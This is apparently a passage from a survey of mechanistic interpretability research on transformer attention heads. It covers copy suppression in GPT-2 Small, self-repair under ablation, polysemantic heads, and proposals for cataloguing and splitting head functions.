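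Part of each circuit stayed the same across conditions. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Previous-token heads and induction heads were concentrated in the part common to all five, which in Pythia 1.4B included all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern. The part that varied consisted largely of connections to heads that attend mostly to the first token or spread their attention widely. In a second, smaller study on subject-verb agreement, the circuits also differed, but each worked well on words from the other bands.

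These findings support cataloguing head motifs rather than whole circuits, because the copying heads appeared in every condition while much of the circuit around them depended on the sample. The findings also make the 78 per cent overlap harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues did not measure how many heads two samples of the *same* task would share, so nobody knows how much overlap to expect when the task stays the same. If that figure is well below 100 per cent, some of the difference between names and colours may be noise. It cannot all be noise, because the experiment on the content gatherers showed that they have a real function.

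Counting shared heads can also hide differences, because two circuits may contain the same head but use different connections from it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the common part than when they kept only the connections ACDC had selected.

They also tested how stable the labels are by sorting heads into four types: previous-token heads, induction heads, heads that attend mainly to the first token, and heads with diffuse attention. Between 77 and 87 per cent of heads kept the same label from one sample of words to another. That is fairly good, but most of the heads were labelled first-token or diffuse, and neither label names a motif. In Pythia 1.4B these two types make up 94 per cent of the heads, and two random labellings with that mix would already agree on about half of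 them.

The labels also depend on the definitions. Halving or doubling the attention thresholds changed between 7 and 35 per cent of them. "Induction" here meant attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which other researchers would call duplicate-token behaviour. Switching to the usual definition, attention to the token *after* that copy, changed the label of about 13 per cent of heads. Anyone comparing catalogues therefore has to compare their tests first. All of these labels come from a single copying task, where a head's type is fairly stable when the words change, but we don't know whether it would stay the same on other kinds of text.

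## A head explained across the whole training distribution: copy suppression

A label based on a head's behaviour on one task may not hold on other text. A stricter test measures how much of the head's behaviour a catalogue entry covers across all kinds of ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues did this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues had labelled a negative name mover, using OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head has one main function, which they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit.

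### The mechanism in one sentence

McDougall and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers raise the logit of "love". Words that have appeared once in a text often appear again, so this is a reasonable first guess.
2. At "and", the query of head 10.7 reflects what the model is currently predicting. The key at "love" matches it, so the head attends there.
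3. The OV circuit writes a vector that lowers the logit of the attended token, "love".

Without the head, GPT-2 Small continues the sentence with "love" again. The head searches the context for the token that the model is about to produce, rather than for the current token as induction heads do.

As an invented example, suppose the head puts 60 per cent of its attention on "love", and full attention would lower the logit of "love" by 2.5. The head then lowers it by 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5.

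| Continuation | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4.0 | 57% | 2.5 | 23% |
| war | 3.5 | 35% | 3.5 | 63% |
| peace | 2.0 | 8% | 2.0 | 14% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true next token. The head cuts the loss from 1.05 to 0.46 if that token is "war", but raises it from 0.56 to 1.46 if it is "love". The head therefore lowers the average loss here only if "love" is the true next token less than about 39 per cent of the time. So copy suppression helps when earlier layers are too confident that a word will recur.

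To see whether real text looks like this, McDougall and colleagues took the 5 per cent of predictions on which the head reduced the loss most. These account for half of its total benefit. In a sample of them, 80 per cent met three conditions:

- a token from the context was among the model's ten likeliest predictions just before the head acted;
- that token was one of the two that the head attended to most;
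- it was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In one case, after the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowered the logit of a second "Adobe", which made the correct next word, "passwords", more likely.

### What the weights show

The OV and QK circuits can each be checked over the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. McDougall and colleagues represented each token by the output of the first feedforward network rather than by its raw vector, because later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to rely on that output to identify tokens. If $E$ is the matrix of these representations, the two tests use

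$$M_{OV} = E\,W_{OV}\,W_U, \qquad M_{QK} = W_U^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,E^{\top}.$$

$M_{OV}$ is the same kind of matrix that Elhelo and Geva used, with $E$ in place of the raw token vectors. Each diagonal entry measures how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, this entry was among the ten most negative in its row. The main exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". The result held up fairly well on real text, where a token that received more than 10 per cent of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24 per cent of cases.

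Each row of $M_{QK}$ represents a predicted token, and its entries show how strongly that prediction would draw the head's attention to each token in the vocabulary. In 95.72 per cent of rows, the largest entry was for the predicted token itself. The head seems to respond specifically to predictions, rather than simply matching similar vectors. Vector similarity could have explained the result because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to produce logits, but the match was much weaker when the researchers used $E$ on both sides.

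These tests are idealised because they assume that the head's query contains one prediction and nothing else, which is never true when the model processes text.

### Keeping only copy suppression

The 76.9 per cent figure comes from an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, the head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token it attends to. McDougall and colleagues restricted this sum in two ways:

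- They kept the vectors only from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with their averages.
- From each vector they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit.

They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $\pi'$ the distribution after an ablation, it is

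$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_{t} \pi(t)\,\ln\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}.$$

They averaged this over OpenWebText for the restricted head ($\bar D_{\text{CS}}$) and for an ablation that replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average ($\bar D_{\text{mean}}$). The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{CS}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%.$$

A score of 100 per cent would mean the restricted head leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and zero would mean it does no better than the head's average output.

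For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so a score of 76.9 per cent does not mean that the rule captures about three-quarters of what the head does. In the "love" example, removing the head's effect gives a divergence of 0.244. Keeping half of the suppression, so that the logit falls by 0.75 instead of 1.5, gives 0.056. The share explained is then 76.9 per cent, which matches the real figure by coincidence. A score in the high seventies is therefore compatible with a large shortfall, although the example does not show that the rule captures only half of the head's effect, because real text mixes many kinds of error.

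McDougall and colleagues also reported other measures and variants, and these differ widely.

| What the test keeps | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression only | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Restriction on what the head writes only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Restriction on which tokens it reads only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Copy suppression only | Average change in loss | 82% |
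| Copy suppression only | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted tokens alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

The 82 and 45 per cent figures differ because head 10.7 raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the 82 per cent figure but not in the 45 per cent figure, so the 45 per cent figure is the better guide to whether the rule predicts the head's effect on individual tokens. The rule does better in the 1 per cent of cases where the head has the largest effect, explaining 88.1 per cent of that effect as measured by KL divergence.

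The last two rows show the most serious gap. The main ablation keeps the attention weights the model computed for the head and only discards most of the tokens. When the researchers recomputed the weights using only the part of the residual stream that directly encodes each prediction, the score fell to 25 per cent. It reached 61 per cent after they grouped related words and fitted two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023), in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, call their poor understanding of this query input the project's main limitation. They had long believed that the head simply read the predicted token's own direction, until an intervention showed otherwise.

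Head 10.7's score of 76.9 per cent is less distinctive than it looks without a baseline. It was the highest score of any head in the last three layers, but many of the others also scored above 50 per cent, even though most of them are not negative heads.

Some of the unexplained share is probably copy suppression that the test was too narrow to catch. The head often suppresses words related to the one it attends to, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons". In 42 per cent of cases of strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed, and in 90 per cent of these the most suppressed token was a variant of it. The ablation keeps only the effect along the attended token's own direction, so it loses part of the suppression of related words. The rest of the unexplained share may include effects on tokens that the model was not predicting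 strongly, and operations that nobody has identified.

The measure excludes the head's influence on later components, because both ablations apply only to its direct contribution to the logits. This omission is fairly small, since removing the indirect effects raised the average loss by 0.0016, from about 3.03, while removing the direct contribution raised it by 0.0102.

### One rule for several negative heads

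Other heads besides the negative name movers also seemed to hurt the model's predictions. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction heads. These attend to the token that induction would predict, such as "Obama" after a second "Barack", and lower its logit. In these narrow tests, the right answer is always a repeat, so a head that suppresses repeats looks harmful. On ordinary text, where many predicted repeats are wrong, the same operation reduces the loss.

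If both behaviours come from copy suppression, heads that show one should tend to show the other. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks, and among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated. This is good evidence that copy suppression is not unique to head 10.7, and the paper's title changed from understanding "an attention head" in the preprint to a "motif" in the published version. However, the evidence outside GPT-2 Small is mostly behavioural, as McDougall and colleagues did not analyse the mechanisms of those other heads in the same detail.

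The common rule also explains why a head can help in one model and hinder in another. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found copy-suppression heads in Pythia models of several sizes (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*). In those models, the heads help with the Mary-and-John task because both names are already strong predictions when the heads act, and the heads suppress the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In GPT-2 Small, the correct name is the stronger prediction by that stage, so the heads suppress it.

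Copy suppression may not explain every head that lowers an answer's logit. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes "cancellers", which lower the logit of the right answer when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. In most of the cases it examines, their output depends mainly on the content of the examples and the query. This is compatible with copy suppression, but the heads could equally be performing a different operation with a similar effect.

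### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one. Suppose an early head raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 and a later copy-suppression head responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the early head removes the increase of 1, but it also leaves the later head with nothing to suppress, so the 0.7 reduction disappears too and the logit falls by only 0.3.

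Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. In the example this is $-0.3 - (-1) = 0.7$.

In the Mary-and-John task, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution to the right name's lead changed. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 per cent of the total compensation. This was an effect of the name movers' output, since replacing what the negative heads received from them almost eliminated the heads' preference for attending to "Mary" over "John". Much of the remaining compensation came from the backup heads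 that Wang and colleagues had seen take over the copying. Unlike the negative heads, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it.

Self-repair therefore makes ablation a poor measure of a head's importance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal of the name movers and found that the right name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. That small drop makes the name movers look unimportant, even though they normally produce the answer. The backup heads look unimportant too, because removing one while the name movers are working changes little. Yet removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

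Gong and colleagues therefore scored each head by how much its ablation effect *grew* once the name movers were removed. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94 under this score, compared with 0.67 under the best score computed on the intact model and 0.5 by chance. The method works well, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair beyond this task, in several model families on ordinary text. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the effect came from normalisation, not suppression. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales everything else up. They estimated that this offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but cautioned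 that the figure was only a rough indication. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that the components that seem to react to an ablation were already opposing the ablated part before anyone removed it. Instead of deleting the main name movers in GPT-2 Small, 9.6 and 9.9, they changed the name movers' signal by degrees. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at $\lambda = 0$ it favours neither name, and at $\lambda = -1$ it favours the wrong one. For each later head they fitted

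$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is the head's contribution to the right name's lead, "own" is the part that does not depend on the name movers, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the coupling. A head that switched on only after a failure would show a bend, while one that always pushes back in proportion would show a straight line. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest, at −0.886, about seven times the next largest.

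The copy-suppression entry predicts this for head 10.7, because the less strongly the model predicts a name, the less there is to suppress. The result therefore supports the entry, while correcting the picture of self-repair as an emergency response. It is weaker evidence for a general law. The GPT-2 test covers ten heads on one task, the straight line holds only between −1 and 1, and other smooth curves might fit about as well. Ahmad and colleagues' other tests, on four larger models, all use the same true-or-false task.

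### Other models and earlier stages of training

No later work in this line has explained another head as thoroughly as 10.7. In Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying, but with much weaker effects. They suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression among them. On the Mary-and-John task, the Llama-2 models showed no clear division between heads that promote the right name and heads that suppress it. *All's Fair in Love and Love* reports that no other head looked as clean when the researchers projected its output onto the directions of the tokens it attended to.

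A different method gives some independent support in GPT-2 Small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes an attempt to break the output of attention layers into learned features without deciding in advance what to look for. Some of these features suppress a token that appeared earlier in the context.

It is still unclear why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues conjectured that the heads reduce overconfidence, correct crude copying by earlier layers, or offset a tendency to repeat the current token that arises when a model uses one matrix for both input and output. They proposed looking at when the heads form. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did so for three Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. For a period early in training, the models preferred the wrong, repeated name. At the worst point, Pythia 160M chose correctly only 31.7 per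 cent of the time.

Some heads were already copying the repeated name when the head that would later suppress it gave it less than 1 per cent of its attention. A thousand training steps later, that share was 85 per cent and accuracy was recovering. When Dahiya and Blondin put the fully trained head's weights into the early model, they closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap to the final model's performance, depending on model size. The order of events fits the conjecture about crude copying best, though it doesn't rule out the others. The researchers chose the suppressing heads by their effect on this one task, so we don't know whether those heads follow the full copy-suppression rule on ordinary text.

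### One head out of 144

Head 10.7 can be used to argue for or against the catalogue. A short rule describes most of the head's effect across the training distribution, unites behaviours that researchers had named separately, and predicts how the head responds when others fail. But GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and explaining this one took five researchers a full paper. Even in this unusually clean case, the rule leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained on a generous measure and more than half on a stricter one.

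The labour is a weaker objection to a catalogue than it seems, because each entry can be reused for every model in which the motif appears, and the entry for copy suppression has already been useful in Pythia. The labour would matter much more to someone trying to explain all of GPT-2 Small head by head, especially since removing this head's direct contribution raises the model's loss by only about a third of 1 per cent.

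The gap in the QK half is more damaging. The entry describes well what head 10.7 writes once it attends to a token, and it narrows down which tokens the head will attend to, but it does not specify how strongly. Someone who finds a copy-suppression head in a new model can therefore predict the direction of its effect on a given sentence with some confidence, but not the size.

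## Heads that do more than one job

Head 10.7 may be unusual in having one main function. Most heads in GPT-2 Small seem to do several unrelated things, which gives critics of the catalogue their first objection:

1. A catalogue names each head after one operation.
2. Many heads perform unrelated operations on different inputs.
3. On many inputs, therefore, the name misdescribes what the head is doing.

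Researchers call a head polysemantic if it performs several unrelated operations on different inputs, and monosemantic if it performs only one. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that polysemantic heads fundamentally limit any scheme of discrete names. It also argues that such names are a crude, dictionary-like classification that hides how heads are related.

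Even catalogued heads can be polysemantic. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied head 12.0 of Pythia 1.4B, which scored highest in that model on their test for succession (predicting the next item in a series). They ran the model on 128 passages of ordinary text, replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average, and looked at which predictions got worse. Succession accounted for only 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completed acronyms ("MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager ("), copied earlier tokens, and predicted items further along in a series, such as "third" after "first". Another 28.7 per cent of the reduction fitted none of these descriptions.

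The 38.2 per cent figure is, if anything, too high, because Gould and colleagues credited succession whenever the right answer was the successor of any of the five tokens the head attended to most. However, predicting a later item in a series is closely related to predicting the next one, and the head's OV circuit does favour later items over earlier ones. Acronyms have no such connection to succession. An analyst who knew only the name "successor head" would therefore miss much of what this head does.

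### Why a head can have several jobs on its own

Polysemanticity first became a problem in the study of neurons, the units that make up a feedforward network. A neuron computes one number $a(x)$ from the residual stream and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w$. A head's output has more freedom:

$$\text{neuron: } a(x)\,w \qquad\qquad \text{head: } \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

Some neurons in vision models respond to both poetry and dice, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Such a neuron writes the same vector in both cases, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish poetry from dice. When several neurons jointly carry several meanings like this, the meanings are in superposition.

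A head does not need this help. Suppose its OV matrix is the sum of two pieces,

$$W_{OV} = p_1^{\top} q_1 + p_2^{\top} q_2 .$$

The head writes $q_1$ when the attended vector points along $p_1$, and $q_2$ when the vector points along $p_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are at right angles, later components can read either one without interference. A head in GPT-2 Small has room for 64 such directions. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition.

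Whether polysemantic neurons imply superposition depends on how superposition is defined. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses the term only for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, and under that definition even neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Either way, researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible explanation for it.

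In attention superposition, several heads share one operation, so no single head shows it clearly. Someone who inspects heads one at a time would miss the operation, so a catalogue would omit it rather than misname it. The evidence for attention superposition is mostly indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer, letting each learned feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they tied each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

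He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found that about a quarter of the units they learned from attention layers draw on several heads. But one of their examples, a unit that performs induction for the word "you", draws almost equally on two recognisable induction heads, so inspecting either head would have revealed the operation. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. However, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report that attention computations in a small language model typically span several heads.

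### A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-known estimate of how many heads are polysemantic dates from 2024. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. For each layer, the researchers joined the outputs of all 12 heads into one long vector and trained an autoencoder on it. Each feature $i$ is then a direction with one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the head's share of the feature is

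$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

For each head, the researchers took the ten features in which it had the largest share and read texts on which those features were active. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. They concluded that the other 130 heads, about 90 per cent of the total, perform at least two tasks.

The researchers checked one of these heads, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features had suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. The researchers wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

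The 90 per cent figure estimates how many heads have a second job, but not how much of a head's work that job makes up. The shares $h_{i,k}$ come from the autoencoder's weights, so a feature active once in a million tokens counts as much as one active in every paragraph. The figure also depends on which features a human reader recognises as related. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some monosemantic heads because a pattern was not evident from ten features. Some of the 14 clean candidates may also have other jobs that appear only in features further down the list.

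The survey found that 90 per cent of heads appear to have more than one role, and in many cases it could describe the roles. He et al. misread this finding when they cite the survey as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90 per cent of heads.

The survey also showed that heads with the same name can behave differently. Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, and it was unclear why the model needed both. The features of head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. On repeated random tokens, 5.1 put less than 30 per cent of its attention on the induction token when only one token matched, but more than 70 per cent after longer matches. Head 5.5 put about 70 per cent of its attention there after a single match.

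The researchers then took passages of real text with longer matches and changed a token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the induction token fell from 55 per cent to 5 per cent, while head 5.5 still gave it 43 per cent. A catalogue entry for induction that records how sharply a head matches would already capture this difference.

### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Autoencoders may group or split a head's behaviour in misleading ways, so it helps to look at what the head itself does on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to do this for several heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. The results for three of these heads were quite different from one another.

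Earlier work on how the model breaks lines had identified an early-layer head that helps to measure the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also does two other things. The model's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the remaining three digits, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends from later to earlier pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

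These last two behaviours could be a single one, since both link pieces of something the tokenizer has split. To test this, the researchers collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs on which it wrote most strongly. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. These clusters are only suggestive, because the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that determine attention. But the three behaviours also accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw, which made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

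Even in this clean case, the obvious description was partly wrong. The attention patterns and the features behind them suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cut-off they do not explain. A catalogue entry based on the examples would have been wrong about 1990.

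The answer-selection head may be the opposite case, where one operation looks like several. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. They found heads that attend from the end of the prompt to tokens with a "correct answer" feature and copy that option's label. They warned that they had labelled the heads' roles for this prompt and did not expect the heads to play only those roles on other text.

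On ordinary text, none of the examples that most strongly activated the answer-selection head were multiple-choice questions. The head was active during sentiment classification, for instance, and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. The head's query, key and output vectors formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters. But the features involved differed completely between kinds of text, so the head could still be performing many operations that merely follow a similar template.

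Luger and colleagues therefore multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix $W_K$ and searched for other features that $W_K$ maps to nearly the same direction. The closest ones marked other kinds of relevant content. These features are almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but $W_K$ removes most of the difference, so the head's attention can hardly depend on which of them is present. Some of the ten million features in their dictionary would line up by chance, but chance would not favour features with related meanings.

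Their best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the head precise enough to test. The second problem seems more serious, since "attends to relevant content" could describe almost any head that copies something useful.

The remaining head is in the middle layers and attends mostly between places, people and teams. In test sentences it picked out the item that did not belong. For example, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. The researchers generated 185 sentences stating that five cities are in the same country, when one is elsewhere. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

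The head does this by giving less attention to the cities that do belong, which is why Luger and colleagues call it same-set suppression. After they subtracted the average across countries or cities, a country's query vector had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with the keys of other cities. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.) In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. Because attention weights sum to one, lowering the attention on some tokens raises it on the others. If the four home cities score −2 and the foreign city scores 0, the foreign city receives 65 per cent of the attention among the five and each home city receives 9 per cent.

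On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples are not about places, and others involve places all in the same region. In one passage the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts.

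The other 51 African countries fit the account less well. When these replaced Ivory Coast, the median attention was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but less than a third of the original. Something besides a mismatch between countries must have made the head attend to "a" in the original text. The researchers believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

Same-set suppression is not yet a full catalogue entry, despite the 98 per cent figure, because the account covers the QK circuit but not what the head writes once it has found the odd one out. "Suppression" here means reducing attention, whereas in copy suppression it means reducing a token's logit.

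### When one operation has no short description

A neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, so it can often be summarized fairly by listing the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. By contrast, a head's attention score can sum dozens of separate matches between query and key directions, and its output can vary in dozens of dimensions. The number of independent directions in a matrix is its rank.

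A head can have a high-rank OV matrix and still do only one job, such as copying. If the matrix had rank one, $W_{OV} = p^{\top} q$, the head would write some multiple of $q$ whatever it attended to, so it could not copy "Sally" in one text and "Bob" in another. Copying therefore needs many dimensions, but "raises the logit of the attended token" describes it completely. The answer-selection head may also need many dimensions, but nobody has found an equally short description for it. Luger and colleagues count this difficulty as a separate obstacle, because some heads may be hard to describe even when researchers know they do only one thing.

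It can also be unclear what counts as one operation. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Certain heads attended from the second "Mary" to "Sue" because of two independent feature matches. A feature for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. One could count these matches as two operations or as one operation that uses two clues.

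Jermyn and colleagues grouped their learned features by the heads that carried them, to see whether operations divide into narrow rules, such as completing "keep … in" with "mind", and broad ones, such as general copying. A clear division would make a head's jobs easier to count, but the groups ranged smoothly from small to large, with no gap between narrow and broad. The results are preliminary. If they hold up, there may often be no exact count of the jobs a head does, which would weaken both the 90 per cent estimate and any claim that a particular head is monosemantic.

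### Replies to the objection

One reply is that an apparently polysemantic head may do a single thing that researchers have described too narrowly. For example, head 10.7 was described as suppressing names, but this was one case of copy suppression. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction in a model that tracks entropy. The direction becomes more active both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic.

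This reply needs a broader description that is specific enough to test. Head 10.7 has one, but the answer-selection head does not. The reply also does not help when a head's jobs really are unrelated, as succession and acronyms are.

For those heads, a catalogue can list operations instead of heads. Head 12.0 of Pythia 1.4B would then appear under both succession and acronyms, with a separate test for each. This answers the objection as stated, because the catalogue no longer gives each head a single name. But it makes the catalogue harder to use, since an analyst has to work out which operation is active on a given text. That is easy for the line-width head, because the current token is a line break, the last three digits of a year or the end of a long word. It can be difficult for head 12.0, because, as Gould and colleagues point out, either "Second" or "FLC" could be the right continuation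 of a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation".

Polysemantic heads also make ablations harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that removing such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not what it does. They suggest the problem grows with model size but give no measurements. One remedy is to test the ablation separately on inputs that require each operation, as Kissane and colleagues did with head 10.2.

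Another remedy is to remove only part of the head. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition to write the matrices of each head and feedforward network in GPT-2 as sums of single-direction pieces at right angles to one another, then learned which pieces the model needs for a task. A few pieces were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely on tasks such as the Mary-and-John sentences, and they concluded that name movers contain several overlapping subfunctions.

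The evidence is not enough to support that conclusion. The decomposition produces several pieces for any matrix of rank above one, and a head that copies many different names needs many directions for that job alone. So several directions can matter even when the head performs a single operation. The method is more promising for making ablations selective than for counting a head's jobs.

Defenders of the catalogue can also point out that some heads do mostly one job, including head 10.7 and perhaps the survey's 14 candidates. He et al. observe that induction mostly happens within single heads, though they believe other operations are spread out. Even when a head has a second job, its main label will still predict most of its behaviour if that job is rare or weak. But the survey did not measure how large the second jobs are, so it is unclear how many of the other 130 heads a main label would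 describe well. If it would describe only a few, a catalogue that names whole heads would cover only about a tenth of GPT-2 Small's heads.

### What would settle a case

Luger and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a head is polysemantic. For the line-width head, researchers would look for weights for three new heads, one each for years, split words and line breaks, and check that the three together reproduce the original head's output. When Luger and colleagues wrote, nobody had done this for any head in a language model. The line-width head is a good candidate because its behaviours are so clearly separate, and the pages that Lin and Chanin announced should make it easier to find similar heads in open models.

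Reproducing the output is not enough by itself. For any matrix $A$,

$$W_{OV} = A + (W_{OV} - A),$$

so two heads with the original attention pattern and these two OV matrices would reproduce any head exactly, whether or not it has two jobs. Each new head must also do one job and stay nearly inactive on the others. Removing the head for years, for instance, should leave the handling of line breaks intact.

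Splitting a head also changes how its jobs compete for attention. Suppose that, at one position, a token for job A scores 4, a token for job B scores 3 and the attention sink scores 0. The original head gives them 72, 27 and 1 per cent of its attention. If each job has its own head, the other job's token scores 0 there, so the A token receives 96 per cent of the attention in one head and the B token receives 91 per cent in the other. Together the new heads write much more than the original did. A split will therefore work best for heads whose jobs rarely arise at the same position, which seems to be true of the line-width head.

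Jermyn and colleagues tried to automate the splitting. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer, and added a penalty for each head of the form

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_{*}\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_{*}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_{*}$, the nuclear norm, grows with the number and strength of the directions in a matrix. This gives an exact criterion for when to split a head. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and let every direction have strength 1. Two unrelated rules with one direction each cost $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} = 2.8$ in one head but only $1 + 1 = 2$ in two, so the penalty favours splitting them. An induction head with ten matching directions and ten copying directions costs $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} = 31.6$. Dividing it into ten heads, each of which can match everything but copies in only one direction, costs $10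 \times 10^{0.75} = 56.2$, so the penalty keeps induction together.

Some heads in the new layer implemented single rules, and others seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the researchers could not get training to work well with many heads. They still thought the approach could probably succeed, but turned to simpler experiments.

A failed split would not prove that a head is monosemantic, because the search might have missed the right weights. For a head such as the answer-selection head, Luger and colleagues suggest writing down what the head does and checking that description against every example in a dataset, perhaps with a language model as the grader. The description must be specific enough for an example to contradict it, and the answer-selection head does not yet have one that specific.

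## How much of a model's computation known motifs account for

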